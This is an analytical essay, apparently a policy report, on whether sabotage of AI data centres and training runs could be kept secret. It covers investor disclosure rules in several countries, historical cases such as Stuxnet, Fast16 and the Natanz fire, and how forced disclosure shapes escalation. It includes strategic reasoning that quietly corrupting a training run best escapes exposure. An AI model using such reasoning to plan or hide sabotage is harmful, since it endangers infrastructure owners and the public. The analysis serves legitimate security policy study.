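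Even if the engineers conclude that somebody tampered with the machines, the public may not find out. At $3 per chip-hour, losing 45 hours on 100,000 chips would cost about $13.5 million. That is far too little to be material for a company like Microsoft or Oracle, so the company would not have to tell investors. Suppliers usually sign confidentiality agreements. If only twelve engineers know, the leak rates estimated earlier from OpenAI's experience (between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 per person per year) imply a 0.2% to 2.4% chance that one of them leaks it within a year. If the company later publishes anything about its failures, it will probably be a table of totals by component.

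Small sabotage could stay secret even after the victim has discovered it, mainly because so little is at stake. A ruined model would be much harder to keep secret.

### When accidents look like attacks

An owner that looks hard for sabotage will also raise false alarms. On a cluster that averages eight interruptions a day, an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off at 17. Chance alone produces 17 or more on about 0.4% of days, or once every nine months. Across 100 such clusters, there would be a false alarm roughly every three days. An owner can raise the threshold, but then it will take longer to notice real sabotage.

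The public has a harder time judging because it sees the failures but not the logs. In November 2026, several large American organisations had technical failures within a week. The table gives the organisations' own explanations, taken mainly from ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and, for Microsoft, from Hanson's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026).

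| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November (accounts differ) | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a July server fix, a surge in traffic and missing capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Equipment work that flooded a network with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A "technology issue" |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
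| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue affecting sign-ins |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Trouble during scheduled maintenance |

The FAA grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or related to a cyberattack. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) ruled out signs of state-sponsored activity.

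Many people didn't believe what the administration said about the outages. According to the Associated Press' *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026), even staunch allies of President Trump accused the administration of lying or hiding the true cause. Without presenting any evidence, the activist Laura Loomer called the outages a coordinated cyberattack and urged the president, who was about to meet the leaders of China and Russia, to come home from Asia. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that shoppers began panic-buying and that Vice President Vance pulled out of a conference to attend meetings about the outages. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters he was 98% certain that it wasn't a cyberattack, which may have been an honest estimate but still left a one-in-fifty chance that somebody was attacking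 the country's banks and airports.

How suspicious seven failures in a week should look depends on the normal rate, which nobody seems to have measured. If outages of this size normally happen three times a week, chance alone would produce a week with seven or more about once every 30 weeks. If they normally happen once a week, such a week would occur by chance less than once every 200 years. The list also grows because news outlets report smaller failures when they are already covering outages. Apple's trouble brought complaints from a few thousand of its hundreds of millions of users, and it might not have made the national news in a week without other outages.

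The outages may also have had a common cause without a common attacker, because organisations are racing to fix security flaws that AI tools have been finding quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on systems that failed to restart after such fixes. But Hanson points out that not all the explanations given for the outages fit this account, since Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA's trouble began with work on a router.

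The evidence favours accidents. Microsoft gave a specific account, in which nearly 14% of the relevant capacity was already offline and, at the worst point, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. The FAA switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other routers and paused further installations, which would be an odd precaution if it privately believed that hackers were responsible. However, each organisation investigated its own failure, sometimes with its contractor, and no federal agency had published an account that examined the outages together. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which used to examine major incidents, had been without members since the administration dismissed them in January 2025. It would have been only a partial remedy, because it had no power to demand evidence and none of its three completed reviews dealt with an accident. Two members of Congress proposed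 a replacement for the board on 17 November.

There was also a real attack that month. Intruders breached an unclassified CIA system used for intelligence from public sources, an anonymous source told Grantham-Philips and colleagues after *The New York Times* broke the story. It was not clear who the intruders were or what they had obtained.

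## Whether state ownership or control would restore secrecy

If commercial ownership makes an attack hard to hide, attacks on property a government owns outright should stay secret for longer. The best-documented cases come from Natanz, Iran's main site for enriching uranium. The Iranian state owns it, so it has no shareholders, lenders or paying customers. Saboteurs have attacked it with both software and explosives.

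### Stuxnet and Fast16

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and they break easily. Stuxnet took over the equipment that sets their speed and pushed them until they failed. A Dutch mole installed the malware in Iran in the autumn of 2007, according to Zetter in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reproduces parts of the account that participants gave *The New York Times* in June 2012. They said that centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008, while the code sent the control room signals showing normal operation. The attackers expected the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and intercepted messages later showed the Iranians were mystified.

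Outsiders first saw Stuxnet's damage to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count the centrifuges there. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000.

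Officials close to the IAEA put normal breakage at up to 10% a year, or about 220 centrifuges in three months. If the 1,000 failed within three months, losses were more than four times the normal rate, far more than chance could explain. The statistical methods that reveal extra failures in an AI cluster would easily have detected these losses but not their cause, and a bad batch of parts was a reasonable guess. Uranium output also rose that winter, which helped hide the problem.

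The cause came out by accident. Zetter reported in *Wired* that in the summer of 2010 a security firm in Belarus, investigating why some computers in Iran kept crashing, found malicious files on one of them. A programming error had let the worm spread beyond Natanz. That November, Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

President Obama ordered the attacks to continue after they were exposed. Participants said a new version of the malware knocked out nearly 1,000 centrifuges within weeks of the discovery. The inspectors' figures show a loss of that size the previous winter, so either there were two such losses or someone misremembered the date.

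As of January 2024, the American and Israeli governments had not acknowledged the attack, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. That month the newspaper *de Volkskrant* named the mole as Erik van Sabben, an engineer who had died in a motorbike crash. Its reporters had spoken to dozens of people, including 19 who worked for the Dutch security service, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024).

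Iran's ownership of Natanz let it say almost nothing about the attack for more than two years, but it could not control the IAEA inspectors, the Belarusian firm or the officials in Washington who talked. AI data centres have no equivalent of the IAEA, so a state-owned one could lose thousands of chips without any inspector counting them.

Fast16, another piece of sabotage software, stayed secret for much longer. Its makers compiled it in August 2005, probably in the United States, Israel or an allied country. When engineers simulated the detonation of a nuclear weapon, it replaced the true readings from the uranium core with slightly lower ones, so that a working design appeared to fail. Symantec's *Fast16* identifies two commercial simulation programs that the software targeted. David Albright, the physicist who also led the Natanz study, told Zetter that a change of 1% to 5% would not have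 looked odd to the engineers. He thought the target was Iran's weapons programme, though he couldn't exclude other countries.

The code's name appeared in 2017 in a leak of stolen National Security Agency tools, and a researcher found a copy of the code two years later. No outsider understood its purpose until 2026, when researchers used AI to decipher it. It isn't clear whether the victims ever found it.

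Fast16 is the closest known parallel to secretly sabotaging a training run, because its false results gave researchers a reason to blame their own design. State ownership probably had little to do with how long it stayed secret, since engineers at a private laboratory would have seen the same false results.

### The fire of July 2020

At about 2 a.m. on 2 July 2020, an explosion and fire wrecked a building at Natanz. Iran's nuclear agency called the building an "industrial shed" under construction. According to Gambrell (2020), in *AP report: Fire at Iran nuclear site hit centrifuge facility*, an American fire-tracking satellite detected the blaze in the north-west corner of the site, and outside analysts identified the building the same day as a new centrifuge plant. Albright's institute had studied satellite pictures of the plant while Iran was building it.

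Iran confirmed significant damage at Natanz within four days of the fire, according to DW's *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility damaged in fire* (2020). On 8 July, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian used commercial images to show that the damage to the main hall was probably irreparable (*Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, 2020). The next day they revised their view of the explosion in *Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2020), which attributes the difficulty of assessing it partly to Iran's silence and partly to an early shortage of sharp images.

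The government had more success concealing the cause. The day after the fire, officials said they knew what had happened but would not publish it for "security reasons", ClickOrlando's *Messages claiming Iran nuclear site fire deepen mystery* (2020) reports. By the time they confirmed sabotage on 6 September, newspapers had cited an intelligence source who blamed an Israeli bomb, and a previously unknown group of supposed Iranian dissidents had claimed responsibility. The following June, the outgoing head of Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, came close to acknowledging the attack, Euronews' *Mossad's ex-chief hints Israel attacked Iran's nuclear assets* (2021) reports.

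| Operation | Damage became public | Deliberate cause became public | Attacker became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (damage from 2008) | About 2 years | More than 2 years | About 4 years, through the press |
| Fast16 (built in 2005) | Never established | Nearly 21 years | Still unconfirmed |
| Natanz fire (July 2020) | Same day | 66 days, officially | Within days in the press, 11 months for a near-acknowledgement |

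The Iranian state owned or controlled the target each time, so the kind of damage explains far more of this variation than the owner does. Ownership may explain the 66 days. Yandex, a listed company in a country with heavy censorship, blamed drones within hours, although it was reporting raids in an open war.

Iran had many other fires and explosions that summer, and officials blamed nearly all of them on gas leaks or mechanical failures. That may have been true of most of them. But officials said that a blast on 26 June happened at the Parchin military base, while satellite images showed that it happened at a missile plant at Khojir, according to *Mysterious Explosions Rock Iran*, a timeline from the United States Institute of Peace. The images did not show whether the explosion was an accident.

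Governments could once hide destruction on a much larger scale. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people. The public abroad first heard of it in 1976, from an exiled scientist, although the CIA had known for years and kept quiet. Moscow admitted it only in 1989. A closed city and the absence of commercial satellites helped the Soviet Union keep the secret. Iran had neither advantage in 2020. When Israel openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* surveyed the damage from commercial images.

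A state also can't hide the loss of computers that its citizens use. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public services offline, and the public noticed immediately.

### Who owns China's clusters, and what they must tell investors

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest AI and cloud companies, have shares listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba and Baidu also trade in New York. ByteDance, Huawei and DeepSeek are privately held. The three state-controlled telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run their own AI data centres, but they also have outside investors through listings in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

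Companies listed in mainland China follow the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *Provisions for the Administration of the Deferment and Exemption of Listed Company Information Disclosures* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2025. A company need not disclose information if it has solid evidence that the information involves state secrets. It can replace names with code words, summarise the information or leave out key details. If even that might reveal the secret, it can omit the entire announcement that would normally report a sudden event.

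The provisions exempt state secrets from disclosure and also forbid companies to reveal them in interviews, press releases or answers to investors. Trade secrets get weaker protection, because a company that has withheld one must publish it once it leaks or rumours reach the market. The provisions set no such limit for state secrets, so a rumour that someone had sabotaged China Telecom's largest cluster would not end the exemption.

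The company has to record each exemption, get its chairman to sign the record and send it to the regulator within ten days of its next periodic report. Officials can therefore check for abuse without the public learning that anything was withheld. They have some reason to, since the regulator's explanatory note says that a few companies were suspected of using exemptions to avoid their duties. A company also needs solid evidence to claim an exemption for a new kind of secret after it has listed, so a telecom operator would probably want instructions from officials before it withheld news of an attack.

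Chinese law makes it easier than American law does to order a company to keep an attack secret. American officials would struggle to classify what Oracle's own engineers saw. China's state secrets law covers economic development, science and technology, and criminal investigations, and officials interpret these categories broadly enough that they could probably include a burned data hall at Alibaba.

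Alibaba and Tencent have no mainland listing, so the main investor rules that apply to them are Hong Kong's. A company listed there must publish inside information as soon as reasonably practicable. CRRC, a state-owned train maker listed in both Shanghai and Hong Kong, restates Hong Kong's definition in its disclosure rules. Inside information is information about a company that its usual investors don't generally know and that would probably have a material effect on the share price if they did. The duty to publish applies whatever the cause, so it covers a bombing as well as a hack. In that respect it is broader than Item 1.05 of the American Form 8-K.

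The duty to disclose has exceptions. A company need not publish what Hong Kong law forbids it to reveal, and since 2024 the territory has had its own broad state secrets offences. Its securities regulator can also waive the duty when the law of another place, including mainland China, prohibits disclosure. But a company that can't publish promptly is normally expected to request a trading halt, and an unexplained halt at Alibaba would cause much speculation.

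The duty might also apply to smaller losses than the American duty does. Alibaba earned about $18 billion in the year to March 2025, so a $3 billion loss would equal two months of its profit, compared with two weeks of Amazon's.

### What Beijing would know, and what it could suppress

The Chinese government would hear of an attack long before investors did. Under rules in force since 1 November 2025, translated by China Law Library as *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident to the cybersecurity authorities and the police. For the worst incidents, those authorities then have half an hour to inform the national agencies. Organisations under central government bodies have two hours to report. Other companies have four hours to tell their provincial agency, which then has another hour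 to tell the national one. A private developer's report could therefore reach Beijing within five hours, while the pending American rule allows 72.

The company must give its initial view of the cause and any leads on possible attackers, but it gets another 24 hours if it doesn't know yet. It doesn't have to conclude that it was attacked. The definition of an incident includes force majeure and, according to the cyberspace regulator's answers to journalists, hardware and software faults. A developer that mistook sabotage for a broken cooling system would still have to report a serious failure. This covers a case that the American rule misses, although a training run that only produced a disappointing model might not look like an incident. Cases that involve state secrets go through separate channels.

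These rules don't require anyone to tell the public, and the authorities can order Chinese newspapers and social media companies to remove anything they publish. Large events are harder to conceal this way. On 12 August 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people. Residents' videos spread worldwide that night while censors deleted posts in China. A nearby state supercomputing centre had to shut down Tianhe-1A, once the world's fastest supercomputer, and state media reported the shutdown.

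Beijing has no control over foreign satellites, foreign customers who lose their service, or criminals who sell stolen data. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell a database stolen from the Shanghai police that supposedly covered a billion people. Censors blocked discussion of it in China, but foreign reporters called people listed in a sample and confirmed some of the details.

Sometimes the government itself wants to publicise an attack. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, in an operation that it said began in 2022. The ministry chose when to make the accusation and which details to release.

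### American tenants in the Gulf

G42, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building Stargate UAE, a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. In Saudi Arabia, state-owned Humain has agreed to build a data centre for xAI. If somebody attacked one of these sites, the local government would control the police, the wreckage and much of the press, but American companies would have lost the computing power.

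A company has the same duties to investors wherever the data center is. Item 1.05 has no exception for systems abroad, so Oracle would have to consider whether a hack in Abu Dhabi was material, and the loss of one data hall might not be. G42, Humain and OpenAI have no public shareholders. It is therefore quite possible that no company at such a site would have to tell investors about an attack.

Even if a foreign state owned or controlled the infrastructure, the US government would probably find out about an attack. In November 2025, the Commerce Department made its approval of advanced Nvidia chip sales to G42 and Humain conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. Both governments would then know, and either could stay silent for its own reasons.

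Gulf states censored information about the drone strikes in March 2026, but evidently not Amazon's health dashboard. Amazon, however, ran its UAE sites itself and had customers who needed to move their data. OpenAI would have nobody to warn if it lost a cluster used only for training. It would also depend on the UAE for power, and for money because MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, is one of its investors. OpenAI would therefore have good reasons to agree if Abu Dhabi asked it to keep quiet.

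### Nationalising American compute

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme to build artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted earlier that year that the government would end up running such a project. In milder versions, companies would keep the machines but officials would control access, or several developers would pool their chips under government supervision.

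Secrecy depends heavily on who owns the assets. If the government owned the chips, nobody would have to file a Form 8-K after a fire. The government generally doesn't insure its own property, so no adjuster would look for petrol residue, and no lender would have a claim on the hardware. If Oracle still owned the chips but followed government orders, it would still have shareholders, creditors and an insurer. Pooling the chips under supervision might therefore add officials to those who know about an attack without removing anyone else.

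The best precedent for hiding an attack on a government project comes from the Manhattan Project. On 10 March 1945, a balloon bomb launched from Japan struck a power line supplying the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. The reactors shut down automatically and took about three days to return to full output. The public heard nothing because wartime censors had asked editors not to mention the balloons, and editors had agreed so that Japan would not learn that any were arriving. In May, a balloon killed a woman and five children in Oregon, and the government ended the secrecy so that it could warn people.

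That secrecy relied on a world war, a cooperative press and a remote site. A modern cluster would still appear in satellite images, the local fire brigade would still answer the alarm, and Nvidia would still receive the order for replacements. The people who build and maintain the site could also leak, and the leak rates used earlier give a rough idea of that risk.

Suppose 5,000 people know about an attack on a nationalised campus. The government has cleared 4,500 of them, and each has a 1 in 250,000 chance of talking in a year. The other 500 are electricians, delivery drivers and neighbours, with a chance of 1 in 5,000 each. Then

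exposure probability = 1 − (1 − 1/250,000)<sup>4,500</sup> × (1 − 1/5,000)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 11% a year

If nobody had clearance and all 5,000 had the higher rate, the figure would be 63%, so on these assumptions government control could make a real difference. But about 85% of the remaining risk comes from the tenth of the group without clearance, so more vetting of engineers would achieve little.

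Public ownership also brings in new people, because Congress would have to pay for the replacement chips and its intelligence committees would expect an explanation. A few billion dollars might fit in the classified budget, but the whole building programme would not. Amazon alone spent more on property and equipment in 2025 than the roughly $100 billion the United States spends on intelligence each year.

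An administration could not easily nationalise a cluster after an attack to keep the attack secret. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because no law authorised it. A president would probably need legislation, and a sudden request to take over the country's largest data centres would make people ask what had happened to them.

### Whether attacks on American compute are easier to expose

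There is a good case that China could keep an attack secret more easily than the United States could. American cloud companies have investors, insurers and lenders who can demand information, and the government has few ways to silence them. The American press is also free to pursue rumours. China's government can classify a commercial loss as a state secret, and its censors can slow the spread of whatever gets out. It would also learn of an attack early enough to act before most outsiders noticed.

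The difference is smaller when the damage is very visible. Commercial satellites photograph both countries, and American operators would have little reason to withhold pictures of a burning Chinese data centre. An outage at Alibaba's cloud business would affect customers in many countries within minutes. ByteDance also rents computing power in Malaysia, where the provider has no duty to keep secrets for the Chinese government.

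State control may make no difference to secrecy when the damage is very subtle. OpenAI and DeepSeek are both privately held, and each could discover a corrupted training run without telling any investors outside a small circle. If either company mistook the damage for a research failure, its home country's laws would be irrelevant.

The asymmetry is therefore probably greatest for damage between these extremes, such as a fire confined to one windowless hall, or several thousand chips ruined with no visible damage to the building. CoreWeave would have to explain such a loss to its lenders and insurers, while China Telecom could report it to the regulator without announcing it publicly. No known case tests this directly, and if China has already hidden such an attack, there would be no public record of it.

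The attacker's identity may come out more easily when the target is Chinese. If the United States sabotaged a cluster in China, the people who knew would include American officials, their lawyers and members of Congress. Some of them might talk, as participants in Stuxnet did when they described that classified operation to a newspaper while it was still recent. Chinese intelligence officers who sabotaged an American cluster would face far harsher punishment for talking, and no Chinese newspaper would print what they said. Americans might therefore learn within a day that their data centre had burned and within a month that it was arson, but never get a confession from China. The Chinese public might not hear about a fire in Inner Mongolia until an American reporter published who had ordered it.

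## How forced disclosure changes escalation

The government of a country under attack may want secrecy as much as the attacker does. If voters never hear of the attack, officials can retaliate quietly, complain in private or do nothing. Forced disclosure takes away these options, even when both governments would prefer secrecy.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes hide each other's military operations to stop a limited war from growing, a case he first made in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article about the Korean War. Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea from late 1950 until the spring of 1953, and American intelligence soon found out. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war and were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat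 missions, according to Winter-Levy's *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019). Washington kept this secret, and the public learned the full story from intelligence documents about half a century later.

Carson thinks leaders in this position fear public anger and misunderstanding. Hawks at home may demand retaliation, which provokes hawks on the other side, and each government tends to assume the worst about the other's intentions. Secrecy reduces both dangers. People can't demand revenge for an attack they haven't heard of, and a government that hides its pilots shows its rival that it cares about the outcome but doesn't want a bigger war. Each side can see that the other is staying quiet and do the same without an agreement.

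John Schuessler notes in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) that, by Carson's own count, his theory explains 12 of 16 interventions. Those interventions took place in other countries' wars, such as the ones in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. None was an attempt to destroy valuable property on a great power's own soil, so it is a stretch to apply the theory to a data centre in Texas.

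Schuessler also doubts that the theory holds when the stakes are very high. Great powers could have tolerated losing the wars Carson studied, which may be why they were willing to fight them in secret. Schuessler would not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. A leader who believed a rival's AI project threatened their country's survival might likewise prefer an open attack that was sure to work over a secret one that might fail.

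### How a company can end the silence

A government is more likely to keep a rival's secret if nobody else is exposing it. Carson makes this argument himself, as Jessica Weeks points out in the same roundtable. This condition was fairly easy to meet in Korea, where most of the witnesses were soldiers and intelligence officers. At a commercial data centre, the witnesses are engineers, landlords, lenders and insurance adjusters, and neither government can give most of them orders.

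Winter-Levy criticises Carson for saying little about satellites, smartphones and private investigators such as Bellingcat, all of which make covert operations harder to hide. But outside investigators have to notice something first, and they can choose whether to publish. A company that owns the damaged machines can't avoid knowing about the damage, and a law or contract may require the company to report it.

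Suppose China secretly burns down a hall at an American data centre, and both governments want to keep it quiet. The president can ask the owner to wait before disclosing the attack. But if the owner or one of its lenders is likely to talk within a month, the secret will probably last no longer than that, and the public will then learn about the attack and the cover-up together. Weeks thinks democratic leaders who act in secret risk looking weak on security and angering voters by getting around the usual checks on their power. A president who expects a leak may therefore announce the attack first, even if the company has disclosed nothing.

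Carson replied that leaders can limit the first risk. A president who retaliates in secret can brief the intelligence committees in Congress, which shows the more hawkish members that the government is doing something. The briefing also means more people could leak the secret.

Even after a company discloses an attack, both governments can refuse to say who was responsible. Carson uses the term "open secret" for an operation that is widely exposed but officially unacknowledged. One example is American support for Afghan rebels under President Reagan, which newspapers covered extensively. Carson accepts that such coverage makes escalation harder to control, but he thinks refusing to acknowledge the operation still helps control it. Company statements rarely name an attacker, so forced disclosure would often produce an open secret rather than an accusation.

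### When a covert attack pays

The exposure formula used earlier gave every company the same chance of revealing a secret. If each channel *i*, such as a lender, a satellite company or an employee, has its own independent chance *q*<sub>i</sub>, the overall exposure probability is

*q* = 1 − Π(1 − *q*<sub>i</sub>)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the channels. If the attack brings a benefit *B* and exposure costs the attacker *C*, then

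expected gain = *B* − *qC*

The attack pays only if *B* is greater than *qC*.

If the benefit is 5 and the cost is 10, one channel at 0.3 gives an expected cost of 3, and the attacker gains 2. With three channels at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, *q* is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.61. The expected cost rises to 6.1, and the attacker loses 1.1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

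Real channels are not independent either. One government request might keep all three closed, and one newspaper story might open all of them. If they overlapped as much as possible, so that the less likely channels opened only when the most likely one did, *q* would be 0.3 and the attacker would still gain 2. Adding companies to the chain therefore raises the risk less than the formula suggests. But channels that open together also reveal more at once, so any disclosure is more likely to be complete.

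A bigger problem is that an attack can become public without anyone learning who carried it out. Suppose the attacker suffers only if it is identified, and investigators identify it in 30% of the attacks that become public. The chance of identification is then 0.61 × 0.3, or 18%, and the attacker still expects to gain 3.2 even with all three channels. The attacker would expect to lose only if investigators identified it in more than 82% of the public cases. Lenders and insurers who reveal a fire therefore deter the next one only if the publicity helps identify who set it.

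### How attackers might adapt

If exposure usually leads to identification, states will probably carry out fewer covert attacks. But a state that gives up on secretly burning down a data hall has other options. The table compares three, using the same cost of 10 and more invented numbers.

| Attack | Benefit | *q*, one channel | Gain | *q*, three channels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly corrupting a training run | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
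| Secretly burning down a data hall | 5 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.61 | −1.1 |
| Openly bombing a campus | 10.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The attacker does best with the fire when there is one channel, but with three it does best by corrupting the training run, because only the developer is likely to notice and extra lenders or landlords make no difference. If the attacker can't get into the developer's systems, or needs a longer delay than corruption would cause, bombing is the only option that still benefits it.

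In this example, forced disclosure prevents an arson but may cause a bombing. That result assumes that both attacks would bring the same harm to the attacker, but openly bombing a nuclear-armed country would probably bring a far harsher response than an arson that investigators later trace to a foreign government. If the harm from the bombing were 20 instead of 10, the attacker would have a net loss of 9.5 and would prefer almost any other option. Forced disclosure therefore seems more likely to push governments towards subtler attacks than towards open ones, except when a government is desperate.

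Subtle attacks are also more likely to be exposed if they are repeated. Sabotage hidden among ordinary breakdowns would probably delay a large training run by days, not months, so a state that wants a six-month delay might have to attack many times. If each of 20 intrusions has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 64%, slightly higher than for the fire. However, a single attack might achieve the whole delay if it caused a rare kind of error that ruins a model without anyone noticing.

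### Deciding before anyone knows who did it

Forced disclosure also gives the victim's government less time to choose a response. While an attack is secret, officials can wait for laboratory results and intercepted messages before deciding. Once it is public, reporters will ask within hours what the president intends to do. Companies' publication deadlines range from days to months and don't depend on whether the government has decided.

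The damage, and often the fact that it was sabotage, will usually be public before anyone can prove who was responsible. This is a bad time to choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. The participants favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else. They therefore wanted to identify the attacker quickly, which a government can't always do.

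The public may demand retaliation before there is proof of who carried out an attack. Some Americans blamed a cyberattack for the technology outages of November 2026, although the evidence pointed to accidents. After a confirmed arson, people demanding retaliation would be right that somebody had attacked the country, but they would only be guessing who.

Early suspicion of one country also helps other potential attackers. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because it can't compete in AI by other means. If Americans blame China for every burned data centre, Russia can attack with less fear of punishment, and China gains less from restraint because it will be blamed anyway. Publicising more attacks without identifying the attackers could therefore weaken deterrence.

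### Las Vegas Sands and Sony Pictures

Foreign states attacked two American companies in 2014, and the public learned about one much sooner than the other.

On 10 February hackers began wiping computers at Las Vegas Sands, a casino company. Its chief executive, Sheldon Adelson, had suggested a few months earlier that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. The hackers also defaced the company's websites, so people knew at once that something had happened. But few outsiders knew how destructive the attack was, or that investigators suspected Iranians, until *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported it on 11 December. The magazine put the damage at $40 million or more.

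On 24 November 2014, employees at Sony Pictures found threatening images on their screens. Hackers had wiped much of the film studio's network, and they soon published unreleased films, salaries and private emails. They then threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, and Sony cancelled the planned release. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it, and President Obama promised a proportional response.

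| | Las Vegas Sands | Sony Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the damage widely known | After 10 months | Within days |
| American officials publicly name a state | Iran, after about 54 weeks | North Korea, after 25 days |
| Announced American response | None | Sanctions, after 39 days |

The comparison fits Carson's argument, since the government responded openly to the attack that everyone knew about. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much publicity mattered. The Sony hackers wanted publicity and threatened the public, which turned a computer crime into a dispute about free speech. The United States was negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme in 2014 and had a good reason to avoid a dispute over a casino. It had no comparable talks with North Korea to protect. The government may also have responded to Iran in secret.

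The Sony hackers exposed their own attack and a magazine exposed the one on Sands, so neither case is a clear example of forced disclosure. Today's rules might not have forced Sands to reveal much more. The company could have argued that the attack was immaterial, because $40 million was roughly 0.3% of its 2013 revenue of about $14 billion.

Even in the Sony case, publicity did not lead to violence. The United States imposed sanctions on three organisations and ten people, and Obama called the attack vandalism, not an act of war. North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours on 22 December, but nobody has established whether the United States was responsible.

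This restraint is typical of responses to hacking. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, describe how optimists and pessimists see cyber conflict. Pessimists point out that attacks have become steadily bolder, with Russia cutting off electricity in Ukraine in winter and releasing NotPetya around the world. Optimists answer that none of these attacks has provoked an armed response. That record suggests that hacking a training run probably wouldn't provoke one either, but it is weaker evidence about foreign agents burning down a data hall, which looks much more like the attacks that countries do answer with force.

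### What survey experiments found

Experiments can separate factors that occur together in real cases. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) asked members of the public whether they would support retaliation for a hypothetical attack. It varied whether the attack was cyber or physical, how much harm it did, and the certainty and timing of the attribution.

Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack. Covertness made the biggest difference, and support was lower when the attack took a long time to discover and the attacker's identity was uncertain. This was true of both physical attacks and hacking.

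If the result applies to data centres, a company won't calm the public much by stressing that the damage was small. Quick disclosure would remove the dampening effect of late discovery, though doubt about who was responsible would still restrain public pressure to escalate. If a security firm named the attacker in the first week, both restraints would be gone, and the pressure would probably be much greater than if a court named the attacker three years later.

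*Denying the Obvious* describes a more direct test of open secrets. Americans read about a fictional attack on American commercial ships in the Persian Gulf, along with evidence of which country was responsible. Some read that the country had claimed responsibility, and others read that it had denied involvement. In the first of the three experiments, denial reduced support for escalation by about 15 points on the study's scale. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect, so denial may not always work this well. But the newer result suggests that an attacker benefits from denying an attack even after a company has exposed it.

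Future army officers reacted differently. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. Depending on the version, the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor, and used either weapons or a cyberattack. The cadets then chose to respond with military action, a cyberattack, sanctions or nothing. In some cases, they also chose whether to target the insurgents or their sponsor.

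The cadets were more likely to escalate after a deniable attack, but they chose milder responses. Sukin and Hedgecock explain this with an escalation ladder. One step up from a deniable attack, near the bottom of the ladder, carries little risk, while one step up from an open attack by a national army, near the top, could mean war.

Part of the result may come from how the study scored the answers. A response counted as proportional if it matched the type of attack and the attacker, and as escalation if it crossed a major threshold. A cadet's airstrike on Iran was therefore escalation in response to a cyberattack by insurgents, but proportional in response to an armed attack by the Iranian army. This left cadets little room to escalate after an open attack by Iran. The scoring could also explain why the cadets seem more aggressive than the public did in the other experiments, which measured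 support for a response and not whether it went beyond the attack.

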